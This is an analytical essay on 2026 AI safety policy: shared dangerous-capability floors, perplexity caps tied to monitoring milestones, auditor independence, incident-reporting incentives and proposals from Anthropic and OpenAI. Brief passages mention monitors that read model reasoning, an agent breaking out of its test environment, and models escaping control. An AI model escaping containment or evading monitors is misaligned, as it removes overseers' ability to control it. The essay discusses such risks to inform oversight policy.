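A common floor is a minimum threshold that applies to every developer and is measured the same way for each, though a company could still set a stricter one. Anterola and colleagues proposed such floors in July 2026, and their clearest argument for them comes from two models that appeared that April. Testers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it required nothing for Mythos Preview, the more capable attacker.

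Both models would have needed extra safeguards under the proposed floor, which applies once a model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero within a budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, and Anterola and colleagues think a line between "never" and "sometimes" is easier to defend than a line at, say, 5 percent. Testers must fix the budget because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens.

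The number of attempts matters just as much. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, the paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But the interval it uses meets that requirement whenever a model succeeds even once. A model that completes 5 percent of attacks would therefore have a 40 percent chance of triggering the floor in 10 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 60. The paper requires testers to choose the number of attempts in advance, but a common floor would need the same number for everyone.

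The floor determines when a developer must add safeguards. How strong those safeguards should be depends on the expected harm, which the paper calculates by multiplying the attempts per year by their chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $20 million. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $45 million, so the model adds $25 million. The paper then adjusts this added harm for how the developer releases the model. If vetted access exposes the world to a tenth as much misuse as public access, the added harm falls to $2.5 million.

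The paper estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 percent of the level under public access. Only keeping the model inside the company clearly achieves this, by these estimates. Vetted access might, but to confirm that, auditors would have to measure how often impostors pass the identity checks and how often users get around the monitoring.

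These figures leave out how much AI helps defenders. The omission is serious because almost three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other simple attacks, which automated defences are probably best at stopping. But even if defenders stopped all of those attacks, about $18 billion in harm would remain. The trigger doesn't depend on the estimate, so it is more useful than the dollar figures.

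The method produces no number for biology, because attacks are too rare to supply data and current tests mostly measure knowledge. Language models supply knowledge, specialised design tools help alter a biological agent, and laboratory automation helps with the physical work. A good score on one kind of test does little to predict results on the others.

Developers' wording can't replace measurement. The lower biological thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe help for people with limited expertise, but such wording can apply too loosely. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, on a literal reading of its wording, "many models already" gave significant help towards novel weapons, which was not the risk it had meant to capture. Until better data exist, a shared minimum standard for biology could at least put the burden of proof on developers, by requiring them all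 to run the same tests and add safeguards unless the results rule out the danger.

Automated AI research needs a different test, because it could worsen many dangers at once. An auditor would measure AI progress, for instance with an index that combines many benchmarks, estimate the normal trend, and check whether a new model rises above it. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and the pace doubles. After four months, models would be only 5 points above the old trend. If individual models usually land within 5 points of the trend, the auditor couldn't yet be sure that the pace had changed. The test might therefore not confirm an acceleration until months after it began, which may be too late if each model is helping to build the next.

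The strongest objection to common floors is that nobody can enforce them. California penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for falling below a shared minimum. A bad shared test would also mislead every developer at once. Companies would still need their own tests, and someone would have to update the shared one when models outgrew it.

### A shared measure of capability

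Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a simpler common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen before. OpenAI tracks its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each correct token)

Here n is the number of tokens, and a lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent, and 0.80 means 45 percent.

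The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the abilities OpenAI has seen at different scores. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could reason productively in steps. A model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

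He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until their ability to monitor models reaches a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers could set this limit without predicting the next dangerous ability. It would also avoid one weakness of compute thresholds. As algorithms improve, capable models can be trained with too little compute to reach those thresholds, but a better training algorithm would still raise a model's score.

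However, perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Developers can make a model much more capable afterwards, through reinforcement learning or by giving it more time to reason. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models with equal perplexity and found that their capabilities still rose about half as fast as those of the leading open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carried over to the whole industry, a year's progress would take about two years under a cap. The slowdown could be smaller, since developers would shift their effort to whatever the cap didn't restrict.

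The scores are also hard to compare because companies use different test texts and divide them into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that the scores are hard to compare, and that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. An independent body could make comparison easier by keeping a secret collection of texts and scoring every model on it per character, though developers would have to give that body access to their models' predictions.

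In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) supports perplexity as one measure among several and credits OpenAI with publishing figures that help its competitors. This openness carries some danger, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams generally cut more precautions when they knew how close their rivals were. Publishing the scores is safer if a limit comes with them.

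### Findings that the developer doesn't control

A common test works only if developers report the results honestly. Embedded evaluators can help because they see records a company would not choose to publish and can ask about tests it never ran. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in but given them less than the employee-like access they promised in September 2026. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to add evaluators with other expertise and expand its work with existing ones.

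Evaluators who need a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism. A group that publishes an embarrassing finding may not get access to the next model, and the company can find a more agreeable group. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators. A legal right of access would let them criticise a company without losing that access, provided that someone other than the company chose them.

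A developer that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a favourable report. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each auditor independently has a 20 percent chance of missing the problem. If a regulator assigns one auditor, the model passes 20 percent of the time. If the developer can hire four in turn and publish only a favourable report, the model passes 59 percent of the time. Licensing auditors would raise the quality of each audit, but assigning them at random would directly address the shopping.

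Under Anthropic's draft of a federal bill, which leaked in October, evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department but could have certified themselves (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Developers could have paid them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Amodei's later proposal calls for testing by the government or by third parties it licenses.

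Another weakness of audits is that a company can pass by producing good documents. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from the policy it treats as its main one. Evaluators inside the company could check whether the documents describe what staff do.

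Mandatory incident reporting would give regulators evidence that no planned test provides. Amodei's proposal would make developers publish serious incidents, but a company has a reason to hide an incident that will bring stricter rules. Suppose admitting an incident costs $50 million in new safeguards, and a hidden one has a one-in-four chance of being exposed. If the company must still pay for the safeguards after exposure, hiding the incident is cheaper on average unless the additional penalty is more than $150 million. Placing evaluators inside the company might raise the chance of exposure to 80 percent, and a penalty of more than $12.5 million would then be enough. Fines under current state laws are at most $3 million.

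A requirement to publish everything could also make employees less willing to report small mistakes. Aviation handles minor errors confidentially and investigates accidents in public. The AI industry could divide incidents the same way, but an agent that breaks out of its test environment should count as serious even if it injures nobody, because other developers' containment may have the same flaw.

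### Restraint that binds rivals too

Good evidence may show that developers need more time, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation to deal with this. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

1. Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally and when they release it. They publish serious incidents.
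2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test and audit models. Authorities can stop a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Independent evaluators get employee-like access.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A regulator can extend the wait.
5. Authorities can block a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

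The fifth principle would change American law the most, because current state laws let each developer choose its own standard. Under Amodei's plan, a company couldn't escape the standard by editing its framework. States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

The 60- to 90-day wait would limit developers to between four and six generations a year, if each generation depended on the one before. If a company trained a new model every 91 days and each one made research 20 percent faster, the wait would make it lose between 11 and 16 percent of its progress, several times what it would lose under the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying. If each model tripled the pace of research, the company would lose between 44 and 66 percent. The rule therefore slows developers more when AI contributes more to its own development.

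A developer could weaken the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none large enough to count as "much more capable". A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through the wait, instead of with the model just before it.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Their second principle is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can still monitor their models.

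The second principle is stricter than a competitor clause, since a rival's carelessness would not excuse a developer from making its case. But OpenAI has not said what would count as sufficient. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes Altman calling the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI also expects applying the standards to require judgement. Unless others can challenge the developer's judgement, this leaves the same gap as OpenAI's current framework, in which the company decides which safeguards are enough.

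According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as one reason cautious companies need common rules. Developers can't simply agree to slow down, however, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. A narrow exemption could let them agree on safety thresholds and waiting periods, but they could use the same meetings to coordinate prices or keep out newcomers. The exemption should therefore cover only published agreements and expire unless the government renews it. A law that required every developer to observe the waiting periods would make the exemption unnecessary.

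Voluntary agreements are easier to reach, but they do less to restrain rivals. NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "morally binding" but which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could improve the evidence about each company, but a signatory that finds a danger does not have to stop.

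Axios reported that the United States and China also agreed, after a summit in September, on a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel, which might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel doesn't limit what either country's developers may build.

Whether American restraint needs China's agreement depends on how long the restraint lasts. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, WPXI reports. Suppose the lead is nine months, and Chinese developers advance as fast as American ones would without a compulsory wait. If the wait slows American progress by 11 percent, the lead shrinks by 1.3 months a year. If it slows progress by 44 percent, the lead shrinks by more than five months a year and disappears in under two years. Amodei would protect the lead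 with tighter export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures might make the lead last longer, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety.

Some critics think all of this is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control." A ban would remove the need to decide when safeguards are adequate, but it would still require a threshold, because inspectors would have to recognise such a system before anyone finished building it.

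The next Congress may consider some of these ideas. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats will control both chambers from January and that their leaders want legislation. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so he could still oppose a bill.

### Are the leaders writing rules against smaller rivals?

A common floor can protect large developers from competition as well as the public from careless developers. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, or turning regulation to its own advantage. According to InfoQ, he complains that model legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations. He says today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. The definition also counts later training,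 so he fears that a start-up could take on all the legislation's duties by fine-tuning an open model already above the threshold.

Sacks was responding to a passage in Amodei's essay that denies any intention to hinder smaller companies and says Anthropic supports rules that apply only or mainly to frontier developers. Even if that is sincere, it wouldn't protect a start-up from a badly drafted definition, so Sacks is right to ask for a clear one. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion.

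His argument is weaker as a case for raising the threshold to 10²⁷. Models trained with 10²⁵ operations keep getting more capable as algorithms improve, and a pathogen is just as dangerous if a small company's model helped to make it. Legislators could exempt companies with low revenue from most paperwork, as the states do, but still require safeguards for any model that fails a common test of dangerous ability. They could hold a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model responsible only for the changes it makes.

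Safety advocates, by contrast, thought the leaked bill was too weak. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could have suspended a model. Stanciuc reports that critics considered these provisions weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July.

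An "imminent" danger is a poor trigger for a threshold, because testing is meant to prompt action before anyone has a plan to misuse the model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on this point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei called for a federal floor that states could exceed. This looks like a response to the criticism, though Anthropic may have intended something similar all along.

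Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right about the draft, because a law can cover too many small companies and still give the government too little power over the largest ones. Outsiders should therefore judge a company's proposal by whom it covers and what it would have stopped, and compare the full text with the speeches. They can also check whether the rule would have constrained its sponsor in the past year. The proposed wait would have limited how Anthropic used its own new models, while the leaked imminence test might never have applied to it.

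### Rules for changing the rules

Even a good standard needs revision, and developers usually discover that a requirement is expensive before they discover that it is too weak. A framework can correct for this by stating in advance which findings would tighten or loosen a threshold. Pachocki's proposal has the right form, since a limit would rise only after monitoring reached a milestone developers had already agreed on. OpenAI's statement eight days later made the condition vaguer by letting limits rise as "confidence" in safety measures increases, which can happen without new evidence.

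A developer that loosens a standard should name the finding that led it to do so. State laws require a justification within 30 days after a major change. Requiring the justification 30 days before the change would give evaluators time to object and would stop a company from relaxing a safeguard in the week of a launch. Developers could still tighten standards immediately. The delay matters little if the old requirement was merely inconvenient, and a company could request an exception if the requirement was causing harm.

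Competitor clauses need another limit. OpenAI's clause doesn't require it to restore any safeguards it relaxes because of a careless rival once that rival improves. Unless the developer showed again that the safeguard would prevent little harm, an adjustment could expire after three months and the safeguard would return.

Fixed review dates are meant to catch requirements that no longer help. American nuclear regulators kept adding rules and seldom removed any. A developer that reviews each threshold every six months, whatever it is about to release, is less likely to revise one to suit a particular model. Reviewers should ask for evidence for keeping a requirement as well as for dropping it.

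The strongest protection would be to require consent from someone outside the company, such as a regulator or an independent panel, before a threshold is loosened. But whoever consents will get the blame if a disaster follows, and little credit if a useful model reaches people sooner. The FDA faced this imbalance with new medicines. A panel with a veto could therefore allow thresholds to tighten but not loosen, even when the evidence supports loosening them. To reduce that risk, the panel could have a deadline and publish its reasons for refusing. It could also leave testing schedules and other methods to the company, and decide only on changes to the level of risk the company accepts or to its duty to stop.

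### Signs of correction and signs of racing

Outsiders can rarely see why a company changed its standard, but they can compare what it did with what they would expect from correction by evidence and from competition. A rival's release may contain real information about what models can do, so a change that follows one is not proof of racing. Several signs pointing the same way are better evidence than any one of them.

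| What to look for | Suggests correction | Suggests racing |
|---|---|---|
| What came just before the change | A test result, an incident or a scheduled review | A rival's release or the company's own next launch |
| The stated reason | A finding that outsiders can check | Cost, or what a competitor might do |
| Response to an unclear test | Better tests, with safeguards in the meantime | A new definition that the model does not meet |
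| Response to rivals' safeguards | Copies improvements as readily as cuts | Copies only the cuts |
| Who reveals incidents | The developer or its evaluators, promptly | Victims or journalists |
| Who can refuse a loosening | Someone with no stake in the launch | Only the company's leaders |
| Delays when a rival is close behind | Continue until the safeguards are ready | End when the rival releases its model |
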